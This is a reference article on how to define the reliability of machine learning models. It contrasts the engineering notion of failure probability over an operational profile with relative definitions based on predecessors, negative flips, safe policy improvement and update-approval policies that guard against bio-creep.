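# Defining the reliability of machine learning models

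## What a claim of reliability has to specify

The reliability of a machine learning model is, roughly, how far people can count on it to do its job without failing. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Reliability matters because such models now help to read medical scans and drive cars, but people disagree about what a model has to achieve to count as reliable. Some definitions compare the model with another, most often the version it replaces, while others require it to reach a set level regardless of how other models perform. Critics of comparative definitions object that a model could then be called reliable for being only slightly better than a poor one.

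Engineers had a definition of their own long before machine learning, and it is the natural place to begin.

### The engineering definition

NIST, the US standards agency, defines reliability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure", over a set time interval and in stated conditions. It took the wording from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Machine learning was late to take up this approach to reliability. In *Tutorial* (2019), Saria and Subbaswamy complained that the field had no framework for reasoning about failures and their possibly catastrophic effects, and they turned to reliability engineering, the discipline behind bridges and nuclear plants, for one.

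Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, allows the "time interval" to be measured in operating cycles or distance instead of hours, provided the units are clear. The conditions it lists include mode of operation, stress, environment and maintenance. A companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015), expresses reliability as the probability of performing as required over the interval. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to the text-generating systems behind chatbots, defining reliability as the probability of completing a specified number of future tasks without a failure.

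A reliability figure is meaningful only if it is clear what counts as a failure. A failure is an occasion on which the system does not deliver the service required of it under the stated conditions, so the definition depends on what service is required. Suppose a model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer and the case goes to a person. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts this as a success if the model lacked support for an answer, and counts a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure. A clinic that wants an answer every time, and looks only at the answer, would score both events the other way. Failures also differ in severity, and Electropedia's entry *failure* (2015) leaves each field to set its own grades, from insignificant to catastrophic.

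Deciding whether a failure has happened is a separate task, done by a procedure that software testers call the oracle. Oracles make mistakes. Human raters disagree with one another, and Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that language models used as judges have biases, such as favouring longer answers. An oracle can also consistently grade the wrong thing. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give the example of models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The training data often record new arrests, not new crimes, so a model that looks accurate at predicting arrests can be quite inaccurate at predicting crime.

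The operational profile specifies the conditions. It is the probability distribution of the cases and conditions that a system meets in actual use. The last thing to specify is exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Pan and colleagues report that in Californian road tests between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's self-driving cars dropped out of autonomous mode 0.083 times per 1,000 miles and Zoox's 0.593 times. Waymo's cars drove much further, so they had more dropouts in total, 224 against Zoox's 58, and the totals alone would make Waymo look nearly four times worse.

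### The failure probability

For a system that handles one case at a time, the central quantity is the failure probability: the chance that the system fails on the next case drawn from its operational profile. It is a weighted sum over the possible cases,

$$p = \sum_{x} P(x)\,F(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in use, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. Zhao gives the formula for safety equipment, with only dangerous failures counted, and on some simplifying assumptions: a fixed configuration, an accurate oracle, and the same response whenever the same case comes up. If the response varies from one run to the next, $F(x)$ becomes the chance of failing on $x$ and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

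Take a model that reads prescriptions for a pharmacy. Of the prescriptions that arrive, 70% are typed, 25% are in clear handwriting and 5% have smudges. The model reads everything except the smudged ones, so

$$p = 0.70 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.05.$$

In a clinic where 30% of prescriptions arrive smudged, the same model has a failure probability of 0.30. This is why Zhao argues that reliability differs between users. A test with one prescription of each kind would give a score of two out of three, which is not the model's success rate in either place.

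Real models show the same effect. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another in the evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. Weighting these scores by the share of tasks that resemble each test gives an expected score of about 87% if nine tasks in ten resemble the first, and about 59% if nine in ten resemble the second.

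A model with fewer weaknesses can fail more often, so counting weaknesses is no substitute for this sum. In the pharmacy example, a model that fails on all handwriting, clear or smudged, has a failure probability of 0.30. A model that fails only on typed prescriptions has fewer weaknesses but a failure probability of 0.70. Zhao makes the same point with a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

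If cases are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. At the pharmacy, with $p = 0.05$, the chance of reading twenty prescriptions in a row without a failure is about 36%. The cases would not be independent if one doctor had a leaking pen, because several of that doctor's prescriptions could be smudged.

Nobody knows $F(x)$ for every case, so testers estimate $p$ from a sample, and the estimate can make a model look more reliable than it is. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a customer-support service has an estimated probability of serious failure of 1.8%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.9%. A buyer who needed the true probability to be below 2.5% would not yet have grounds to accept the service. More testing of the same kind would narrow the gap between the estimate and the bound, but it would not correct a biased oracle or a sample that doesn't match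 the operational profile.

Pan and colleagues combine these elements into a "reliability triangle". Its corners are a definition of failure, an operational envelope and documented evidence, and a claim that lacks any of them is not valid. The envelope defines where the claim applies by specifying the intended users, the inputs, the tools the system depends on, and the drift and hostile conditions that its makers expect. An operational profile also specifies how often each condition occurs, which is necessary for calculating a failure probability.

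### Neighbouring concepts

Accuracy is the concept closest to reliability. In machine learning it usually means the share of correct predictions on a fixed set of test data. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes statistical learning theory, the classical theory of the field, as equating reliability with accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data. This is a special case of the engineer's notion of reliability. Accuracy equals $1-p$ when the test data match the operational profile and the failures are exactly the wrong answers, but often neither condition holds.

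Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change. A model can be robust and still perform poorly, for example if it fails on 40% of cases in every hospital in the country. Saria and Subbaswamy thought robustness was too narrow to define reliability, partly because it leaves out failures caused by misuse, such as when poor documentation leads people to use a model for a task it wasn't designed for.

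Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60 in 100 right is perfectly calibrated, but it still fails 40 times in 100. According to *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), predictions can also be wrong within subgroups even when the mean predicted probability equals the overall rate of events. The word "reliability" can mislead too, because statisticians use it for one component of the Brier score, a standard penalty for bad probability judgements. That component measures calibration error, so in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) a reliability of 0 is perfect and a reliability of 1 is the worst possible.

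Safety concerns harm, and a system can be safe without being reliable or reliable without being safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system may fail often and stay safe because its design makes every failure harmless. A railway signal that turns red whenever something is wrong would be an example. A system that hardly ever fails may still be unsafe if those failures are catastrophic. Security concerns attackers, who choose inputs that serve their own aims. Those inputs need not follow the operational profile, so a low failure probability gives little assurance against attacks.

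The sense most likely to cause confusion comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Coston and colleagues define reliability in this sense as the extent to which a test or model gives repeatable, consistent and stable output across users, occasions and instruments. Validity is the separate question of whether it measures the right thing. A psychometrician would therefore call a model reliable in this respect if it gave the same patient the same wrong diagnosis every time, though an engineer would call it a failure. A model can also predict well without being reliable in the psychometric sense. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes two models that showed no clear problems in the usual checks of generalisation, calibration and robustness but diverged as measurements of the underlying quantity.

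Official vocabularies don't remove the ambiguity. ISO/IEC kept two entries for reliability, one for systems and one for cybersecurity. Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;Internet of Things&gt;* (2020) takes its definition, "consistent intended behaviour and results", from an information-security standard. This definition doesn't mention a time interval or conditions.

### "More reliable than" and "reliable"

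"B is more reliable than A" doesn't imply "B is reliable", because B can fail less often than A and still fail too often for its intended use. Four invented models illustrate the difference. They all do the same high-stakes job, meaning that one failure can cause serious or irreversible harm, and they share the same operational profile and definition of failure. Unless stated otherwise, the figures are true failure rates, not test results.

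| Model | Predecessor | Fails on | Change from predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 40 in 100 cases | – |
| B | A | 36 in 100 cases | 10 failures fixed, 6 added |
| C | none | 5 in 1,000 cases | – |
| D | C | 6 in 1,000 cases | 1 more failure per 1,000 |

Model B improves on its predecessor, A (the model it replaces), despite six negative flips, which are cases that A got right and B gets wrong. Model D is worse than its predecessor, C. Yet B fails sixty times as often as D. If cases are independent, B has about a 1% chance of handling ten of them without a failure, and D has about a 94% chance.

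Under a relative definition, a model's reliability depends on how it compares with its predecessor, a fixed reference model, a person or current practice. If a model counts as reliable when it fails less often than its predecessor, B is reliable and D is not. Under an absolute definition, a model is reliable if it meets a stated level, regardless of how other models perform. Many such levels would make D reliable and B unreliable.

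Comparative claims are still useful, and "more reliable than" may be the only claim that matters to someone choosing between A and B. But comparative claims need the same specification as absolute ones. On a different operational profile, where B's six new failures are common and the ten it fixed are rare, A would be more reliable.

### Requirements for a definition

This reference assembled the following requirements as a yardstick for the rival definitions. They do not come from any single standard or paper.

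- A definition should name what counts as failure, under which conditions and over how much exposure. Otherwise two people can agree that a model is reliable and mean different things by it.
- A model should not meet the definition merely because its comparator is bad.
- The bar should rise with the cost of failure. NIST notes that some types of failure cause greater harm, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, asks how many nines a vision system's reliability needs before anyone trusts it to inspect an oil pipeline.
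- Someone should be able to check the claim on finite evidence. "Never fails on any possible input" is out of reach of ordinary testing for a model with an enormous range of inputs.
- A useless model should not meet the definition. A model that always abstains never gives a wrong answer, but its coverage, the share of cases on which it does answer, is zero.
- It should be clear when the claim lapses. A change to the model, its instructions or its users can undercut the evidence. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, add that people learn over time when to trust a system, and that an update can silently remove the grounds for what they learned.

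Someone who defines reliability as improvement on what came before could fairly say that the requirement about bad comparators begs the question, and it does disfavor relative definitions from the start. The reason to keep it is that model B fails on more than a third of high-stakes cases, and calling it reliable only because an earlier model failed on more would not help a buyer decide whether to use either. There is also a tension between the seriousness of failures and the limits of evidence, because the rarer failures have to be, the more cases it takes to show that they are rare.

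## Reliable as better than the previous model

Under the simplest relative definition, a model is reliable if it fails less often than its predecessor. Other versions require a different kind of improvement over the predecessor. Models A and C have no predecessor, so only B and D can serve as test cases for these definitions.

### Reasons for comparing

The main argument for a relative definition is that people usually have to decide whether to replace a model they already use. A hospital might run model A, which fails on 40 cases in 100, and be considering B, which fails on 36. If it rejects B for falling short of some absolute level, it keeps A and patients are worse off, at least where running no model isn't an option.

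Often nobody has agreed on an absolute level of reliability. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) reports that there was no commonly accepted way to certify systems that learn, and lists principles that researchers had borrowed from older industries to decide how much risk to tolerate. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) says that acceptance criteria can come from an existing system, with the threshold set above or below that system's current performance.

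The best-known precedent is a railway safety principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It is one of the principles for accepting risk in EN 50126, the European railway safety standard. A 2017 French decree applies the same idea to metros, trams and similar transport, requiring a new or modified system to be at least as safe overall as the existing system or comparable ones.

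The French rule has more safeguards than a requirement to be "better than the last one". *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide to the decree by the state agency STRMTG, lets builders compare a new system only with one that has a good operating record and that the authorities accept as a reference. Builders also have to allow for advances in engineering practice since the reference system was built. They can't offset a higher risk of derailment with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians, and they can't take credit for drivers who switch from cars to trams, because that would lower the safety of future systems. STRMTG reserves comparison for cases where no relevant technical standard applies.

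Comparisons are also easier to check, because testers can run A and B on the same cases. An unusually hard batch then lowers both scores, and much of the noise cancels. A and B are both right or both wrong in 84 cases out of 100, and those cases contribute nothing to the difference. On the usual approximation, if testers saw a four-point gap on separate samples, they would need about 800 cases per model to rule out chance at the 5% level (one-sided). On shared cases, they would need about 270.

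Finally, people adapt to the model they have. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a system that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor, unaware of the change, may make new errors by trusting it.

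Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers labelled objects as defective or not. Workers could accept an AI's recommendation, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or do the task themselves and earn nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average, and workers had to learn when the AI was wrong to make money. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers' scores improved if the update added no new errors, but if it did, they scored lower than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn which recommendations to trust. Performance settled again after the disruption, but the AI's mistakes followed a simple rule, such as failing on blue squares, and real users may take longer to notice a change.

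### A lower failure rate

In symbols, the simplest version counts the new model as reliable if

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} - m,$$

where $m$ is the improvement that the buyer demands. With $m = 0$, B is reliable and D is not. A buyer can also set $m$ below zero to tolerate a small loss. The size of that loss is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss against a comparator that a test will accept as "not worse". D passes if the margin is at least one failure per thousand cases.

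It also matters whether the margin is absolute or proportional. A buyer who demanded two fewer failures per 100 cases would accept B but could never accept a successor to C, because C has only 0.5 failures per 100 cases. A proportional margin avoids this problem. B has a tenth fewer failures than A, while D has a fifth more than C.

This version of the definition is close to how developers already choose between releases. Sheng and Lu (2026) observe in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that people judge each new release of a leading language model almost entirely by its average accuracy.

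The same update can raise average performance for one user and lower it for another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares human grades of how relevant a passage is to a search query with grades from successive language models. On one dataset, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% with one set of instructions and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. By this definition, GPT-5 Mini is reliable for a user with the second set of instructions but not for a user with the first.

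### Better on more cases

Another approach is to count how often the new model does better than the old one. Aman, Simmhan and Prasanna (2014), in *Holistic Measures for Evaluating Prediction Models in Smart Grids*, proposed two measures for forecasts of electricity use and called them relative measures of reliability. They compared models with a simple average of past consumption at the same time or on the same day of the week, but the formulas work equally well with a previous model as the baseline.

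Let $o_i$ be the electricity used in period $i$, $f_i$ the model's forecast and $b_i$ the comparator's forecast. Relative improvement, or RIM, is

$$\text{RIM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i, \qquad C_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |f_i - o_i| < |b_i - o_i| \\ 0 & \text{if } |f_i - o_i| = |b_i - o_i| \\ -1 & \text{if } |f_i - o_i| > |b_i - o_i| \end{cases}$$

It runs from −1, if the model always loses, to 1, if it always wins. Volatility adjusted benefit, or VAB, takes the size of each win into account:

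$$\text{VAB} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d_i}{\sigma(d)}, \qquad d_i = \frac{|b_i - o_i|}{o_i} - \frac{|f_i - o_i|}{o_i},$$

where $\sigma(d)$ is the standard deviation of the improvements $d_i$. The inspiration was the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh a fund's returns against their volatility.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a building uses 100 units of electricity every hour and the comparator is always off by 10. A new model is off by 9 in nine hours out of ten and by 100 in the tenth. Its RIM is 0.8, which looks excellent, but its VAB is about −0.3 because the large error outweighs the nine small gains. Aman and colleagues recommend RIM only where occasional large errors are acceptable, which makes it unsuitable for most high-stakes uses.

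For models that either succeed or fail on each case, the error is 0 or 1 and RIM is the fall in the failure probability. B scores 0.04 and D scores −0.001, so the verdicts are the same as before. VAB is more informative here because it also reflects how consistent the improvement is. Without the division by $o_i$, B's VAB is about 0.10. A model that fixed four of A's failures and added none would have the same failure rate as B but a VAB of about 0.20.

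### No new failures

A stricter version looks only at what got worse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured this with the negative flip rate,

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_{\text{new}}(x_i)\,\bigl(1 - F_{\text{old}}(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the number of test cases and $F(x_i)$ is again 1 if a model fails on case $x_i$ and 0 if it does not. A case adds to the total only if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. B's negative flip rate over A is 6%. D's over C is 0.1%, assuming that D fails wherever C did and on one more case per thousand.

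Sheng and Lu instead divide the number of flips by the number of cases that the old model got right, which makes B's rate 10%, or 6 in 60. Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model preserves, which is 90% for B. They call an update globally compatible if its score is 100%, and locally compatible with a particular user if it preserves the correct answers on cases where that user trusted the old model. B could meet this weaker condition for a doctor who did not trust A on any of the six flipped cases.

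A very accurate model can preserve nearly all its predecessor's correct answers even if most of its few errors are new. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) therefore added a second score, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. This score does not measure how common errors are. It is 83% for both B (30 of 36 errors) and D (5 of 6), although B fails far more often.

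They were partly interested in other software that depends on a model. In one example, a finance department uses a text-reading model to scan receipts and keeps a list of fake company names such as "G00gle llc.". An update makes the model better overall but worse at telling zeros from the letter O, so it reads the fake name as the real one and the fraud goes through.

Any of these measures becomes a definition only once someone sets a limit. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an earlier formulation that caps the negative flip rate at either zero or a chosen constant. D is reliable under a cap of 1% but not under a cap of zero, and B is unreliable under both.

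A cap of zero is hard to meet because retraining alone causes negative flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would cause a negative flip on about 5.2%. Large improvements don't prevent negative flips either. Moving from AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced them on 3% of images. The one sure way to avoid them is to copy the old model, but that also keeps its errors, so a copy of A would have a negative flip rate of zero and still fail on 40 cases in 100.

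Developers can reduce flips during training, however. Yan and colleagues' method penalises a new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with an extra penalty on cases that the old model got right. In one test it cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

#### Language model updates

Updates to language models show the same pattern. When Yu and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5, agreement with the human grades improved on both of their datasets, but they measured a regression rate of 5.7%. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, the rate was 6.7%, even though the newer model's agreement was far higher.

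Some apparent flips are noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of two small open models, ten times each. A question counted as changed only if its success rate moved by more than random variation would explain. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the average success rate rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions improving and 10.3% deteriorating. Physics got worse overall, while the other three subjects got better. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, 15.3% of questions improved and 12.7% deteriorated, but chance alone could have produced that many deteriorations.

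Cacioli also checked how well a single run detects these changes for the Llama pair. In the single run, 329 questions seemed to have changed, but 83 of them had not changed by the stricter test. The run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed by that test. A negative flip rate from one run is therefore a rough estimate. For models whose answers vary between runs, it makes more sense to look for cases where the chance of success has fallen.

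If users could tell in advance which answers had flipped, they could send those cases back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs across several updates of small open models and found none that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions but often a poor one on code. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model. Only one of the three trials they discuss produced a clear net gain (1.8 percentage points), because sending cases back also discards answers the new model got right.

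### No worse, with high probability

Real buyers have estimates of failure rates, and an apparent improvement may be luck. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn it reward, build this uncertainty into the requirement. A policy is the rule by which the program chooses an action in each situation. Its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $\rho(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, a new policy is a safe improvement when

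$$\Pr\left(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge \rho(\pi_{\text{old}})\right) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small accepted chance of error, such as 5%.

The difficulty is that nobody has run the new policy yet, and running it could do harm. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, estimate its return from records of the old one. They multiply the return of each recorded episode by a weight,

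$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often count for more. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take. Subtracting an allowance for chance gives a lower bound.

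Suppose a clinic's old policy gave dose 1 to a random 80% of patients and dose 2 to the rest, and a proposed policy would give each dose to half. In 1,000 records, 60% of patients recovered on dose 1 and 70% on dose 2. Each dose 1 record gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each dose 2 record a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated recovery rate under the new policy is 65%, against 62% under the old one. But half of the total weight comes from the 200 patients on dose 2, and the estimate's 95% lower bound is about 60.8%, which is below 62%, so the clinic should keep the old policy for now. With 2,000 records in the same proportions, the bound would be just above 62%.

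If a program tries thousands of policies on the same records, some will look good by chance. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the records to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails the test, the program proposes no change. The user chooses the floor, which in the experiments was an estimate of the old policy's return. If that estimate is too low, a policy can exceed the floor and still be worse than the old one. The guarantee covers only one update at a time. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) clarifies that over $k$ updates, the bound on the chance of at least one bad policy rises to $k\delta$.

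Weighting works badly for long tasks, because the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead count how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy copies the old policy's probability of taking that action. Elsewhere it is free to improve. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is no more than $\zeta$ below the old one's, where

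$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated gain}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the size of the return, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage in a simulation built from the records. If this gain exceeds the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees an improvement.

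The first term is very large in practice. One of Laroche and colleagues' test problems was a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and $\gamma = 0.95$. With $\delta = 0.05$, reducing the first term to a tenth of $V_{\max}$ would take an $N$ of about 33 million. They treat $N$ as a setting to tune, and the evidence for their method in practice comes from simulations, in which it beat earlier methods both on average and in the worst runs.

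For a model that handles one case at a time, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected return is $1-p$. The requirement is then evidence that the new model's failure rate is no higher than the previous model's. B will meet it once testers have enough cases. D will meet it only through an unlucky sample or a margin wide enough to allow its higher failure rate. Thomas and colleagues note that calling a policy safe in their sense is a statement about what people believe given the data, not about the policy itself. B could therefore fail the test and later pass it with more data, even though the model is the same.

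### Where the versions disagree

| Requirement for the new model | B, replacing A | D, replacing C |
|---|---|---|
| Fails no more often than its predecessor | Reliable | Not reliable |
| RIM above zero | Reliable | Not reliable |
| No negative flips | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Negative flips on at most 1% of cases | Not reliable | Reliable |
| No worse than its predecessor, with 95% confidence | Reliable, given enough test cases | Not reliable |

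B is reliable when judged by its average, but not when judged by its new failures. Capping flips at 1% also reverses the verdict on D.

Whether the flip count or the average is the better guide to B depends on what people do with the model's answers. Suppose doctors know exactly where A fails and check those 40 cases in every 100 by hand, so none of A's failures reaches a patient. If the hospital switches to B and the doctors keep checking the same kinds of case, all six of B's new failures reach patients, so the flip count is the better guide. If nobody was checking A's answers, the same switch cuts the failures that reach patients from 40 to 36, so the average is the better guide. Neither definition takes into account how closely people check.

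### Who calls this reliability

Aman and colleagues use the word "reliability" most directly, presenting RIM and VAB as measures of it, but they describe it more broadly as how consistently a model produces similar results. Srivastava and colleagues call backward compatibility a "reliability concern" and say that an update decreases reliability when it introduces new errors. Sheng and Lu contrast average improvement with "sample-level reliability", meaning that correct answers stay correct after the update.

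The other authors define something else. Bansal and colleagues define compatibility, Yan and colleagues define regression, and both Thomas and colleagues and Laroche and colleagues define safety. The French railway rule is also about safety. Cacioli's "reliable change", a term from clinical psychology, means a change in either direction that is too large to be measurement noise. Saria and Subbaswamy judge reliability against a specification of the desired behaviour and treat updates as maintenance. None of these authors argues that beating its predecessor is enough to make a model reliable.

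## The objection that a small gain over a poor model is not reliability

Critics object that these definitions count a bad model as reliable whenever the model before it was worse. A hospital that followed the simplest definition would trust B, which fails on 36% of cases, and reject D, which fails on 0.6%.

The argument has four steps:

1. Beating a predecessor by a margin $m$ shows only that $p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} - m$.
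2. If nobody knows $p_{\text{old}}$, all that follows is $p_{\text{new}} \le 1 - m$. With a required gain of four points, a model could fail on 96 cases in 100 and pass.
3. Calling a model reliable for a high-stakes job implies that its failures are rare enough for people to count on it.
4. So beating a predecessor does not, on its own, justify calling a model reliable.

If the buyer does know $p_{\text{old}}$, the comparison becomes informative. If A fails on 40 cases in 100 and B is four points better, the buyer can work out that B fails on 36. But that is an absolute failure rate, which the buyer can judge without considering A further.

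A defender of relative definitions would probably reject the third step. "Reliable" may work like "tall" or "expensive", which only make sense relative to a group. A car that people called reliable in 1960 probably broke down more often than one they would call unreliable today. By the same reasoning, B might be reliable for a model of its generation. But the 1960 car is being compared with all the cars of its time, not just with its owner's previous car. Someone who swapped a car that broke down every seven days for one that broke down every eight would not call the new one reliable. And even if everyday usage supported the defender, a hospital would still need to know how many patients B will fail.

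The defender could also say, correctly, that repeated improvement eventually produces a good model, but this can take many updates. If every update cut failures by a tenth, as the switch from A to B did, it would take 40 updates to get from A to a model that fails less often than D. All 40 resulting models would count as reliable, starting with B.

### The choice of comparator

Whether a model counts as reliable also depends on which model it is compared with. B counts as reliable against A but not against C or D, and D counts as reliable against A or B but not against C. Always comparing a model with its immediate predecessor removes the choice, but then the result depends on the order of release. Suppose the developer of C replaced it with a version that fails on 7 cases in 1,000, and then replaced that version with D. D would now count as reliable, although the model itself would be the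 same and users would still be worse off than they were with C.

The model used for comparison can also get worse over time. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes how a model's performance drops when its inputs stop resembling its training data, for instance because a hospital's patients or record-keeping software change. If a model failed on 5% of cases when it was new and fails on 15% now, a replacement that fails on 12% beats it, even though the replacement fails more often than the old model first did.

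First models have no predecessor, so C, the best of the four, can't qualify. Counting every first model as reliable would include C, but it would also include A. The definition needs some other test for first models, and a test that could distinguish C from A could presumably be applied to B and D as well.

### Repeated comparison

Small losses add up if each version is compared only with the last one. If a test allows a loss of one percentage point per update, C's successors could pass it twenty times in a row and go from failing on 0.5% of cases to failing on 20.5%. A proportional margin doesn't prevent this. If each update added a fifth more failures, as D did, twenty updates would raise the failure rate from 0.5% to about 19%.

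Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be no more than slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software, which is quick and easy to change. More updates also give bad ones more chances to pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable candidates, a developer who submits twenty of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent.

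Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for approving updates to a diagnostic model. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the model detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the model clears. They counted a new version as acceptable relative to an old one if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

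In one simulation, the developer kept proposing slightly worse models. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every two updates left both measures 1.25 points worse. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average number of bad approvals in the worst stretch of 15 rounds and the sensitivity of the last approved model.

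| Policy | Test for a new version | Steady decline: bad approvals | Final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | – | – | 15.00 | 71.1% |
| Reset | Acceptable against the latest approved version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Acceptable against the first version | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| BAC | Acceptable against all approved versions, with a limit on errors | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
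| BABR | As BAC, with a limit that loosens when models improve | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |

Bio-creep happened consistently under Reset. Reset approved about nine updates on average, which lowered sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5%. Feng and colleagues left Blind out of this simulation's results because it always ended with a useless model.

Baseline did well against steady decline but badly when the proposals' performance rose and fell. The first model in that simulation had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so once performance improved, much worse versions could still pass. Baseline approved about 42 updates, and the last approved model was about five points worse than under Reset, BAC or BABR.

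#### How the policies with error control work

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so a gradual decline counts as an error even when each step seems acceptable. The policy tests a candidate against every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. To be approved, an unacceptable candidate must pass every test, including at least one it should fail. If each test wrongly passes a candidate with probability at most $\alpha_t$, the chance of approving an unacceptable candidate is also at most $\alpha_t$, however many earlier versions there are.

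The policy then limits the total over all candidates whose tests fall in the same window of 15 rounds:

$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{window}} \alpha_t \le 0.2.$$

The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window to at most 0.2. Each candidate uses up part of the 0.2 until its tests drop out of the window. If the window were infinitely long, no part would ever become available again, and the policy would soon approve almost nothing.

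BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", raises its limit when models improve. A version that proves better than the last benchmark on both measures becomes the new benchmark. The limit is then 0.2 × (1 + the number of new benchmarks in the window), so two new benchmarks would raise it to 0.6. A developer can't inflate the limit by switching between two similar models, because each new benchmark has to beat the one before.

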